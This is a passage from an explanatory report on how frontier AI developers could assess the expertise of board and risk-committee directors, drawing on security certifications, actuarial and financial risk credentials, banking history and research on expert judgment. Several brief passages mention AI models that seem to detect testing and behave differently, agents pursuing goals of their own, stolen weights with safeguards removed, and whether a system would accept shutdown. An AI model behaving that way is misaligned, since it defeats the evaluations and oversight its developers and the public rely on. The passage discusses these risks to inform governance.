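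Effort may not make up for a lack of expertise. One non-expert director met the company's technology and security chiefs every two months to go through security issues in detail. The technology chief regarded the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director, with no immediate benefit to the company's security.

In these interviews, Lowry and colleagues recorded what experienced people believe about good oversight, but they did not measure whether companies with expert directors were safer. Expert directors have an interest in saying that boards need experts, and non-experts have an interest in saying the opposite. The researchers also interviewed only five expert directors and found some participants through earlier ones. The security executives agreed that boards need experts, which strengthens the case somewhat because an expert on the board makes the executives' work harder.

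Lowry and colleagues identified experts by their work histories, so their interviews support having a director who has run security but provide little evidence about whether that director should also hold a certificate.

### What a security background adds to AI oversight

In the invented release decision, the safeguards stopped almost every attempt by the company's own testers to get round them. A director with a security background would probably focus on the few attempts that succeeded. Attackers can keep trying and share what works, so one successful method may matter more than hundreds of failed ones. The director would also ask whether the testers were as patient and well funded as a real attacker, and what the company would do when a safeguard fails.

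The same director would worry about insiders. An employee with legitimate access can do things that no outside tester would attempt, and managers often dislike discussing the risk because it sounds like an accusation. Security professionals are used to limiting what trusted colleagues can do without assuming that any of them is dishonest, which is also good preparation for challenging a friendly chief executive.

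Security expertise is most directly relevant to preventing theft of the model. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that the developer sets during training, can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. A board's vote to delay a release could fail to protect anyone if a criminal group or a foreign government copied the model a month later. A retired head of the US National Security Agency, like the one OpenAI appointed to its safety committee, has presumably defended networks against such attackers, which many AI researchers have never had to do.

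The CISSP covers some of this. ISC2's *Exam Guidance for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists model weights and training data among the assets that holders should know how to protect. It also includes testing whether attackers can fool a model or extract information from it, and giving AI agents only the access they need for their tasks. Limiting access helps even when nobody understands why a model misbehaves, because the limit works the same way whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

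But the guidance on the CISSP treats AI mainly as something to protect, or as a tool for attackers and defenders. It doesn't cover how to tell whether a model is misaligned, which a director would need to know to make sense of the transcripts in which the model seems to have noticed the test. A security specialist might compare the model to malicious software that behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst, and this is a good reason to distrust the reassuring score. However, malicious software has an author with a purpose that analysts can often work out, whereas a model's tendencies come out of training, and its own developers may not know what they are or how the model would behave after release.

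Security professionals also have more chances to learn from failure. Companies suffer breaches every year, and their security teams study what happened and change their defences. Until recently, ISACA devoted 30% of the CISM exam to managing incidents, which makes sense when an organisation can usually contain an attack and recover. Expecting to recover and learn could mislead a director who is weighing the risk of a biological weapon or a permanent loss of control, where there may be no recovery and no earlier case to study. A security specialist could still ask about worst cases, but would have little more experience of them than anyone else on the board.

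A security background is a strong qualification for one seat on a frontier developer's risk committee, particularly if no other member has protected valuable secrets from a capable attacker. A director with that background should still learn about model evaluations and misalignment, just as one with a machine learning background should learn about security.

### Certification as a floor

Defenders of certification can reply that it is meant to screen out unqualified people, not to identify the best leaders. An employer who requires a CISSP will reject some talented people, but will also avoid hiring a security manager who has never worked in security. Certification bodies can also withdraw a credential from someone who behaves badly, whereas no one can revoke the experience listed on a CV.

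The UK Cyber Security Council made a version of this argument in written evidence to Parliament in January 2026. It proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill under which companies and regulators would judge staff "with regard to" the council's professional titles. It wanted a recognised benchmark without making any one certification compulsory. The council awards the titles, so it isn't neutral, but its proposal is a sensible way to use a credential whose predictive value nobody has established. An organisation can treat the title as good evidence and still accept other evidence from people who don't have it.

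Even using a credential as a minimum requirement needs some evidence that people without it do noticeably worse. In cybersecurity, the case for such a requirement rests mostly on the common-sense view that knowledge and experience help. That may be enough for an employer with hundreds of applicants, who loses little by turning away a few good ones. A frontier developer looking for a director with experience of both security and AI may have only a handful of candidates, and losing the best of them over a missing certificate would be a serious loss. The developer could accept a CISSP, a CISM or a Chartered title as proof of basic security knowledge, and let other candidates prove it through their work.

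ISC2 is developing a separate certification in AI security and hopes to start trial exams in early 2027. Axios reports that it will probably suit people who have some cybersecurity experience but aren't necessarily veterans. The certification could help an AI developer hire the staff who protect its models, but a director will more often need to judge whether the person who leads those staff is telling the board everything.

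## How do actuaries and financial risk managers certify judgment about rare losses?

Actuaries estimate what uncertain future events will cost insurers and pension schemes. They often have to plan for a loss that their company has never suffered, whereas security teams can learn from last year's breaches. Financial risk managers do similar work to actuaries, mainly in banks. Both groups have formal qualifications, which a frontier developer could accept as evidence that a director understands risk management.

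### How someone becomes a chief actuary

Fellowship is the highest qualification from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK professional body. According to IFoA's *Fellowship*, students must pass or gain exemptions from ten core subjects and two specialist ones, then pass an advanced specialist exam or write a dissertation.

Actuaries also need supervised experience. IFoA's *Personal and Professional Development* requires students who joined since 2019 to record two years of work before they become Associates and a third year before they become Fellows. Each entry describes a task and what the student learned from it, which the student must discuss with a supervisor or line manager. Some topics are compulsory, including how to present results to people without technical training. At the end, a Fellow signs a form. Students have at most 1,024 characters, or about 170 words,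 to explain what they learned from each task, so the supervisor's opinion is probably worth more than the log.

Once qualified, actuaries must follow binding technical standards. The main one in the UK is *TAS 100* (2023), issued by the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that sets standards for accounting and actuarial work. An actuary who makes an important judgment must justify it, consider credible alternatives, and record enough for another competent person to assess it. If a lasting decision depends on the judgment, the actuary must also tell the client which circumstances would require a review.

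A reviewer cannot use one year's results to verify an estimate of a very rare loss, a problem that AI boards also face. The reviewer can still check whether the actuary considered another model, admitted that the data were thin, or adjusted an assumption to get the answer the client wanted. The IFoA can discipline members who fall short of the standard, even when no disaster follows.

For certain roles, such as chief actuary of an insurer, a Fellow also needs a practising certificate, which is in effect a licence. IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026) requires applicants to have completed a training module for the role within the past two years. They must also disclose anything that might make them unsuitable, such as insolvency or a regulator's adverse finding, and give a specific example of how they have shown each listed competency.

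The list includes much of what a director needs. A chief actuary must be able to challenge the board's decisions, raise concerns with regulators where appropriate, and change their mind when new information justifies it. An actuary who signs opinions at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, must uphold a view "even when under influence and pressure to change it". This requirement is very close to the personal part of independence in challenge.

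The evidence applicants provide is less impressive than the list. They choose their own examples, which can come from volunteering, and interviews and references are optional. The UK's Chartered cybersecurity title has the same weakness. Panels of experienced actuaries do assess the written actuarial applications without knowing who wrote them, which helps.

The certificate lasts 12 months. Holders declare each year that they still meet the criteria and must demonstrate it again every third year. IFoA's *Practising Certificates* lists decisions from October 2024 to September 2025. In total, IFoA declined 9 of 91 new applications and none of 1,106 renewals. It asked for more information about 52 of the new applications, which suggests that assessors examined them.

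The figures don't show whether a renewal process that rejects nobody is too lenient or works by deterring people who no longer qualify from applying. The IFoA can also revoke a certificate between renewals when it has serious concerns about someone's work.

Even with all these checks, the IFoA does not claim that a certificate holder is competent to be chief actuary of a particular company. The company's directors have to make their own enquiries. A credential for directors of AI companies would need the same limit, because someone ready to oversee one developer's risks might be unprepared for another's.

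### The shorter routes: CERA and FRM

Enterprise risk management means looking at all of a company's risks together, including how one could set off another. Actuaries who specialise in it can earn a further credential, Chartered Enterprise Risk Actuary (Analyst in the US), or CERA. Actuarial bodies from several countries created it in 2009, and the CERA Global Association reviews each member body's proposed route to the credential.

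Actuarial bodies set different requirements for the Chartered Enterprise Risk Analyst (CERA) credential. Fellows of the US-based Society of Actuaries take one additional exam and one module, according to the Society's *Chartered Enterprise Risk Analyst (CERA)*. In the UK, Associates and Fellows take a specialist exam and attend a seminar, according to Actuarial Careers' *The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries*. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Enterprise Risk Management and Modeling Online Course for CERA Qualification* describes a self-paced course that meets the enterprise risk requirement for the Society's candidates.

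Only 69 of 174 candidates (39.7%) passed the American exam in November 2025, according to the Society of Actuaries' *November 2025 Examination Results* (2026). Fewer than half (873 of 1,952) passed even the society's exam in basic probability in May 2026, according to its *May 2026 Examination Results* (2026). A low pass rate shows that candidates can't pass by attendance alone, but it doesn't prove that the exam tests the right things.

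The best-known credential for financial risk managers is the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP). GARP's *FRM Program and Exams* describes two four-hour multiple-choice exams, the first with 100 questions and the second with 80. In November 2025, 47% of candidates passed the first and 50% the second. Candidates study for about 240 hours on average, far longer than any of the courses for directors.

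FRM holders also need two years of relevant full-time work. GARP's *FRM FAQs* accepts a wide range of jobs, including trading, auditing and consulting, if dealing with risk is a meaningful part of them. Once certified, holders are only "strongly encouraged" to continue their education, in GARP's words.

### What the exams ask about extreme losses

The Society of Actuaries publishes its past papers, and its *Enterprise Risk Management Exam CFE 101* (2026) gives a good idea of what candidates face. In one question, a bank's chief risk officer worries that its main risk measure, value at risk, hides the worst scenarios. Value at risk is the loss that the bank expects to exceed only with some small probability. At the 99.5% level over one year, that means once in 200 years. The alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond that point.

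Candidates learn that the four worst simulated losses were each €50 million too low, and have to explain how the correction affects value at risk and expected shortfall. Suppose the bank ran 1,000 simulations, so that the worst five make up the 0.5% tail, and takes the fifth-worst loss as its value at risk. Correcting the four worst doesn't affect the fifth, so value at risk stays the same. Expected shortfall, the average of the five losses, rises by €40 million (four times €50 million, divided by five).

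A director could use this lesson without doing the calculation. Value at risk gives a threshold that losses should rarely exceed, but not how large the losses beyond it could be. A report that a model's safeguards fail in 0.5% of attempts has the same gap, because those failures could be harmless or include complete instructions for a weapon.

Another question tests judgment more directly. Candidates must criticise an analyst's proposal to find the two or three most likely scenarios and divide resources evenly among them. A good candidate would presumably point out that the most dangerous scenario may not be among the most likely. Later, candidates must recommend whether a reinsurer should expand to an island still recovering from a tsunami, and justify the recommendation from their earlier analysis. This task is quite similar to a release decision, except that the examiner supplies all the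 facts and nobody present wants a particular answer.

FRM candidates study extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating losses larger than almost any on record. The 2025 objectives, as reproduced by the training company Aswini Bajaj Classes, include the theory's peaks-over-threshold method, in which an analyst picks a high threshold, fits a curve to the losses above it, and extends the curve to estimate rarer and larger losses.

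Candidates must also explain why it is difficult to backtest a model, which means comparing its estimates with the losses that followed. If a bank estimates the loss it should exceed on 1% of days, it can expect two or three such days a year, so it soon finds out if the model is badly wrong. But it would expect to wait 200 years for a single loss that exceeds an annual one-in-200 estimate.

Stress tests partly avoid this difficulty because they don't require an estimate of how likely an event is. The analyst assumes that something terrible has happened, such as a collapse in house prices, and works out whether the company would survive. However, someone still has to think of the event to test.

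The last subject is model risk, the danger that the model itself is wrong. Under TAS 100, actuaries should consider whether a model takes enough account of extreme events, and whether several risks could occur together, so that spreading them no longer gives the usual protection. They should also consider how other companies exposed to the same risks might behave. In AI, one such company would be a competitor that releases a dangerous AI model under the same commercial pressure.

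### Twenty years without a disaster

An example shows why this leaves so much to judgment. An insurer has kept records for 20 years and has never had a disastrous loss. Its managers put the chance of one at 1 in 200 each year. If they are right and the years are independent, the probability of 20 years without such a loss is 0.995^20, or about 90%, so the record fits their estimate very well.

Twenty years without such a loss are also consistent with a much higher risk. If the true annual chance were 1 in 50, four times the managers' estimate of 1 in 200, the insurer would still have a 67% probability of 20 clean years, compared with 90.5% under the managers' estimate. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should end up only 58% confident in the managers' figure (0.905 divided by the sum of 0.905 and 0.668).

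| True chance of disaster each year | Probability of 4 clean years | Probability of 20 clean years | Probability of 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 50 | 92% | 67% | 13% |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 36% | Under 1% |

The insurer would need almost 600 years of records to have a 95% probability of seeing even one such loss. Frontier AI developers have had models in wide public use for about four years, and a clean record of that length can rule out little, as the first column shows. The calculation overstates even that, because it assumes that the risk stays the same each year, while the models keep becoming more capable.

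Estimating the size of the loss is no easier. Suppose that in two of the 20 years, the insurer's losses exceeded £20 million, though neither loss was a disaster. The peaks-over-threshold method gives this formula for the one-in-200 loss:

L = u + (β/ξ) × [(p/q)^ξ − 1]

Here u is the £20 million threshold, p is the chance of exceeding it in a year (1 in 10), and q is 1 in 200. The scale β (£10 million in this example) describes how far losses tend to go past the threshold. The shape ξ (xi) describes how slowly very large losses become rarer as their size increases.

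The one-in-200 loss is about £50 million if ξ is close to 0, £89 million if ξ is 0.5, and £210 million if ξ is 1. Two large losses are far too few to tell these values of ξ apart, so the actuary has to choose one using experience from elsewhere, and that choice affects the estimate more than everything in the insurer's own records. The standard requires alternatives and sensitivity tests because of cases like this, where reporting only the £50 million figure would hide most of what the client needs to know.

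### Equitable Life

Much of the close supervision of British actuaries dates from the near-collapse of Equitable Life, a mutual insurer founded in 1762. Until 1988, it sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into an income. The guarantee looked cheap while interest rates were high. When rates fell in the 1990s, it became very expensive, and Equitable tried to limit the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in July 2000 that it could not do so. Equitable stopped taking new customers that December.

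Lord Penrose's inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that Equitable's problems began long before the court case. For years, the company had told customers that their policies were worth more than its assets could support. For much of the 1990s, Roy Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary, the person responsible for warning the board about the company's finances. The non-executive directors depended on actuarial advice and lacked the skills to challenge it.

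Equitable had a fully qualified actuary in the right post, but his qualification did not help because he would have had to warn the board about his own management. A frontier developer would repeat the mistake if it put its best-qualified safety expert in charge of releases and then relied on the same person to tell the board whether the releases were safe.

Sir Derek Morris reviewed the actuarial profession for the Treasury. His final report, in 2005, recommended that the Financial Reporting Council independently oversee the profession and take over its technical standards. This is why the Council, rather than the IFoA, now writes TAS 100. The reform focused more on actuaries than on the directors who had failed to question them. Actuaries must now suit their reports to their readers' knowledge and correct any misunderstandings they become aware of, but the readers still need no qualification.

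### Bank experts before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a harder test of risk credentials, since banks employed many trained risk managers and the FRM had existed for about ten years. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves that its models put at 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under a bell curve, even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. This implies that the models were wrong, even though highly qualified people were using them.

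The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, later replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses, and American and European authorities began requiring large banks to undergo regular stress tests. Those reforms don't show whether a bank with more experts on its board would have been safer.

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson studied US banks, identifying financial experts among the independent directors by their careers. Banks with more of these experts took more risk and performed slightly better before the financial crisis, but performed markedly worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had simply picked experts who would agree with them. They suggest that the experts supported extra risk because it looked good for shareholders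 at the time.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was paid a lot relative to the chief executive, and reported to a risk committee that met often. Banks with high scores before the crisis had smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk management in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

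Both findings can be true because expertise and a powerful risk officer have different effects. Expertise helps a director understand a risky strategy, and a director who understands it may well decide that the risk is worth taking. A powerful risk officer has the job of limiting losses and enough standing to be heard. Ellul and Yerramilli's score even includes whether an independent director on the risk committee has experience in banking and finance. So the same kind of expert could encourage risk on a board that mainly pursues returns, and help to limit it on a committee that has a strong risk officer.

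Neither study proves cause and effect, since a cautious bank may choose to pay its risk officer well and an ambitious one may recruit experts to help it grow. But together with the finding that banks dominated by career bankers failed more often, they are a reason not to treat financial expertise as a measure of prudence. A developer that recruits a former bank risk chief should ask what that person stopped the bank from doing, and whether the bank gave them the power to stop it. Neither study measured credentials, so neither is direct evidence for the value of an FRM.

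### How insurers treat AI

Many insurers have been limiting their exposure to severe AI risk, although they would have a strong financial reason to price it from past losses if they could. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader AI exclusion for several types of cover, including directors' and officers' liability. A director whose policy contains that exclusion might have to defend a decision about AI without the insurance that board members normally rely on.

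An insurer may exclude a risk only because nobody can estimate how large the claims might be, not because it expects a catastrophe. Insurers also depend on spreading risk across customers who mostly don't have losses at the same time, but a fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

Some insurers cover narrower AI failures. For several years, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model performs worse than its maker promised. It can do this because it can run the model thousands of times and count the mistakes. No such count exists for loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack, and a payout would be of little use to the victims if the damage exceeded the insurer's capital.

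Actuarial standard-setters have so far concentrated on AI as a tool for actuaries. The Financial Reporting Council's *FRC publishes updated actuarial guidance on the use of AI* (2024) announced examples to help actuaries deal with bias, governance, stability and explanation when they use machine learning in their work. The examples would help a director ask why a model's results changed after an update, but they do not cover what the model might do to the public. None of the five questions in the March 2026 enterprise risk exam mentions AI.

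### What a developer could borrow

Disclosure standards would transfer most easily. Under TAS 100, an actuary has to tell the client which assumptions the client or a third party supplied. If the actuary considers one of them inappropriate and it matters, the report should also show how much the result depends on it. The same rules would require the risk report in the invented release decision to state that the managers supplied the assumption that a competitor is only weeks behind, and to show what the recommendation would be if the gap were six months. A director with actuarial training would probably notice if either disclosure was missing, and other directors could learn to look for them in an afternoon.

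Directors could also train through supervised practice, although it would be slow. A future director could attend a risk committee for a year, write down how they would vote before the committee makes each decision, and discuss the reasons with an experienced member. Supervisors would be hard to find, however. Actuaries have many Fellows who can sign a student's form, but very few people have sat on a frontier developer's risk committee, and those who have may have been doing it badly.

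Disciplining directors would require a professional body that they have to join, and rules clear enough for a tribunal to tell when someone has broken them. The actuaries' approach suggests that a tribunal could realistically punish a director who hid a conflict of interest or voted without reading the outside reviewers' objections. It would be unfair to punish a director for approving a model that later caused harm if the decision was reasonable at the time.

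The mathematics of loss data mostly would not transfer, because severe AI losses have no history to fit a curve to. Actuarial training could also do some harm. Someone who has spent a career producing one-in-200 figures may feel obliged to produce one for loss of control over AI, and other directors may trust the number more than they should. But a good actuary should also be the first person on the board to point out that four years without a catastrophe is hardly any evidence that the risk is low. Calibration tests can partly check whether a person's probabilities deserve trust, by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

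A practising certificate would be stronger evidence of risk-management competence than an FRM, because its holder must show experience of challenging a board as well as pass exams. A company could reasonably excuse a candidate with either qualification from questions on basic risk management. It would still have to ask about model evaluations, and about a time when the candidate told a board that its figures were not good enough.

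## Can expertise be recognised in a field without agreed methods?

Actuaries can examine one another because they largely agree on what counts as good work, even when they can't check an estimate against events. AI safety researchers may not agree to that extent. If they don't, a nominating committee has no obvious way to tell whether a board candidate is an expert. Directors face the same difficulty when two of the company's experts disagree about a test.

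### Kuhn and the preparadigmatic argument

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described fields without agreed methods in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, meaning a past achievement, with its concepts and methods, that they treat as a model for further work. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own first principles. One of Kuhn's examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when almost every important experimenter had a different view of what it was. Benjamin Franklin's theory won people over partly because it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that had puzzled all the experimenters.

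Examiners can assess expertise much more easily in a field with a shared paradigm. In complexity theory, which studies how hard computational problems are, a trained reader can usually tell what a new theorem contributes without knowing who wrote it. Readers of research on AI alignment often have to learn the author's general approach before they can say whether a result matters.

People in the field often call alignment preparadigmatic, according to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation of the term, but they broadly agree on which problems need solving. This agreement is a hopeful sign, because Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival schools already consider important.

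According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers still need to settle what it means to "explain" a neural network in interpretability, the study of what happens inside one. Some look for the one true algorithm inside the network, while others want explanations that are useful for a particular purpose. An examiner from one group could fail an answer that the other group would accept.

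The problem extends beyond safety. *Position* (2026) applies Kuhn's criteria for good scientific theories to AI research in general and finds that most of it doesn't aim for theories that predict results across different settings. A machine learning professor on the board may therefore come from a less settled field than their title suggests.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains a further difficulty in safety research by comparing it with aviation. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they have accident records and well-understood ways for a part to fail. Alignment researchers also have to show that something will not happen, but they have no such records, and no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none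 that cited an independent check of its central claim. The study was tiny and had only one coder, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

Some researchers think the preparadigmatic argument is overstated. They point out that the Apollo engineers managed a dangerous and unprecedented project by testing parts and fixing what broke, and that AI developers can do much the same. Progress on current models partly supports this view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

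A problem can look solvable before people agree on how to solve it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, gives the opinion that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", while its title warns that the problem is still unsolved. Both can be true if researchers can measure the alignment of today's models reasonably well but have no agreed way to predict that of much more capable ones.

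"Preparadigmatic", meaning without agreed methods, describes some of a director's questions far better than others. Security professionals largely agree on how to restrict access to a model's weights and how to test the restrictions. Some model evaluations also have clear results. If the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden code, anyone can check whether it did. Experts start to disagree when it fails, because they have to judge how likely a more determined attempt would be to succeed. Nobody has a tested method for predicting whether a system far more capable than any existing one would accept being shut down.

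*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, at any given time, alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which. Other sciences have corrected such errors over time, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

### When experience produces skill

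When a field has no agreed methods, whether a committee should trust people with long experience depends on what that experience could have taught them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a dispute about this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were very good. Although they expected to disagree, they mostly agreed.

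Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A person notices a cue and is reminded of what happened in similar cases. This works only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to be informative, and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon learn which infants were ill. Some nurses could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

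Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who could predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. Boards can be misled by luck. Directors who approve ten releases and see no disaster will probably feel that their judgment is sound, even if it isn't.

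Feeling sure of a judgement is no evidence of skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could see who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain when making them. Similarly, a nominating committee's confidence in its impression of a candidate after an interview is no evidence that the impression is accurate.

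*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compares professions where experts do well with those where they do badly. The successful ones included astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts. The unsuccessful ones included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors, whose task resembles certifying directors. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than human behaviour, when those things stayed the same, and when they faced similar problems repeatedly and found out the results.

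Nurses, physicians and auditors are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, the AI safety researchers in Field's survey knew more about safety concepts than the other respondents did, but were less familiar with some harder ideas in machine learning.

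So it makes little sense to ask whether directors in general can have expert judgment. The answer differs for each thing they do:

| Director's task | Regular cues? | Useful feedback? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether testers tried hard enough | Fairly regular, since testers repeat the same mistakes | Yes, when later testers get more out of the model | Auditor checking accounts |
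| Checking who owns a risk and what happens when a safeguard fails | Yes | Yes, from drills and small incidents | Accountant |
| Noticing that managers are evasive | Some, but people differ | Occasionally, and late | Auditor looking for fraud |
| Weighing the argument about a competitor | Few | Partial; nobody sees what a delay would have changed | Intelligence analyst |
| Accepting or refusing a catastrophic risk | Unclear | Almost none | Court judge |
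| Predicting a much more capable system | Unknown | None until the system exists | Long-term political forecaster |

The comparisons in the last column are loose, and even the first row is less favourable than it looks. Models change quickly, so a director who learned the usual testing mistakes on last year's models may miss new ones. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters who had never dealt with a skyscraper whose steel had unexpectedly lost its heat protection.

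The two conditions apply to intuition, whereas a board has days or weeks to think. Careful reasoning can catch errors that a hunch would miss, but time to think doesn't create information. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein cite, highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, even though they could reason as carefully as they liked.

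### Choosing between rival experts

In the invented release decision, one internal expert thinks the testers gave up too early. Suppose the head of testing disagrees. A director who can't settle the question personally has to decide whom to believe, and a nominating committee has to do the same with rival candidates. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records.

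A layperson often can't check the facts in an expert's arguments, but can notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a real, though inconclusive, sign of superior expertise. In the boardroom, a director can ask the head of testing to reply in writing to each of the internal expert's points, then check which ones are left unanswered. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick and smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

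People tend to give too much weight to agreement among experts. Suppose a director thinks a set of safeguards is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. An expert who approves 80% of adequate safeguards and 40% of inadequate ones then approves these. The approval is twice as likely if the safeguards are adequate, so the director's confidence that they are adequate should rise from 50% to 67%. If a second, equally good expert working independently also approves, it should rise to 80%. But if the second expert would have followed the first regardless, it should stay at 67%, however many other followers also approve.

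AI safety is a small field where many people read the same papers and have worked for the same few organisations, so its experts are probably less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. A director who consults two experts can ask whether the second read the test transcripts before hearing the first one's conclusion. If two experts disagree about theory but reach the same verdict on a test, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among five experts from one team.

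Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers approve people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental. Credentials are useful information in security, but in parts of AI safety with rival schools, the committee mostly learns from them which school approved the candidate.

Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the invented case, the head of testing might be defending the team's own work, while the internal expert might have nothing to gain from a delay. Comparing interests fails when all the experts have a similar bias. Most people who know a frontier model well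 depend on its developer for pay or access, and independent safety organisations may find it easier to raise money when the danger looks large. Goldman considers bias across a whole field especially hard for a layperson to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the layperson can recognise the expertise without sharing it. Some claims in AI safety can also be checked later. If an internal expert has said three times that a model could do more than the tests showed, and later testers confirmed it each time, the director has a strong reason to listen the fourth time. Formal forecasting scores apply the same idea more systematically.

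No one has a track record of predicting catastrophes from AI, and a correct prediction would be confirmed too late to be useful. An expert's record on smaller questions can give the director some confidence, but not much, because expertise can be fractionated, meaning that a person is skilled at some tasks in a field but not others. Someone who is excellent at predicting test results may have no special insight into how a far more capable system would behave.

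### Scoring a judge without the right answers

Experts are most useful where nobody has the right answers, which is also where it is hardest to check them, as *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way round this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that any expert judge must do two things: give different responses to cases that differ, and give similar responses to cases that are alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines them:

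CWS = discrimination between different cases ÷ inconsistency on repeated cases

Suppose an examiner writes three risk reports, each on a different AI model, so that the first model is fairly safe and the third is very dangerous. Three directors read all three reports and rate each model's danger from 0 to 100. Some weeks later they rate the reports again, with the names and layout changed.

| | Safe model | Middling model | Dangerous model | CWS |
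|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 225 |
| Director B | 10, 40 | 35, 65 | 60, 90 | 2.8 |
| Director C | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 225 |

Director A's average ratings for the three reports are 20, 50 and 80. To measure discrimination, the examiner squares each average's distance from the overall average of 50, adds up the squares, multiplies by two (the number of ratings per report) and divides by two (the number of reports minus one). That gives 2 × (900 + 0 + 900) ÷ 2 = 1,800. To measure inconsistency, the examiner squares each rating's distance from its report's average, adds up the squares and divides by three (the number of reports, when each has two ratings). All six ratings are 2 points from their report's average, so the result is 6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8. The index is 1,800 ÷ 8 = 225.

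Director B's averages (25, 50 and 75) are in the right order, but the two ratings in each pair are 30 points apart. Discrimination is 1,250 and inconsistency is 450, so the index is only 2.8. With so few reports, someone whose ratings were random and normally distributed would score at least that high about a fifth of the time.

Director C gets everything backwards but receives the same score as Director A. A real person could easily do this by judging reports on how many problems they admit, and so be alarmed by a frank account of a fairly safe model and reassured by a thin, confident account of a dangerous one. The index measures whether a judge applies a rule consistently, not whether the rule is good. On a board, Director C would be much more dangerous than Director B, whose index is about 80 times lower.

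Tests of the index on people have had mixed results. Weiss and Shanteau report two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, tried it on a task closer to a director's. In the first of their two studies, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in a set of flying scenarios. CWS scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, and flight experience made no difference.

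Repetition is also a practical problem because a director is likely to remember a report about a biological weapon, however well the examiner disguises it. Someone who remembers and repeats all their old ratings has an inconsistency of zero, which makes the index infinite.

An examiner could still use the index to screen people out. If a candidate rates the same report 10 one month and 40 the next, nobody should rely on either number. A high score would only mean that the candidate's ratings are stable enough to be worth comparing with known answers, where those exist.

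### What an examiner could mark

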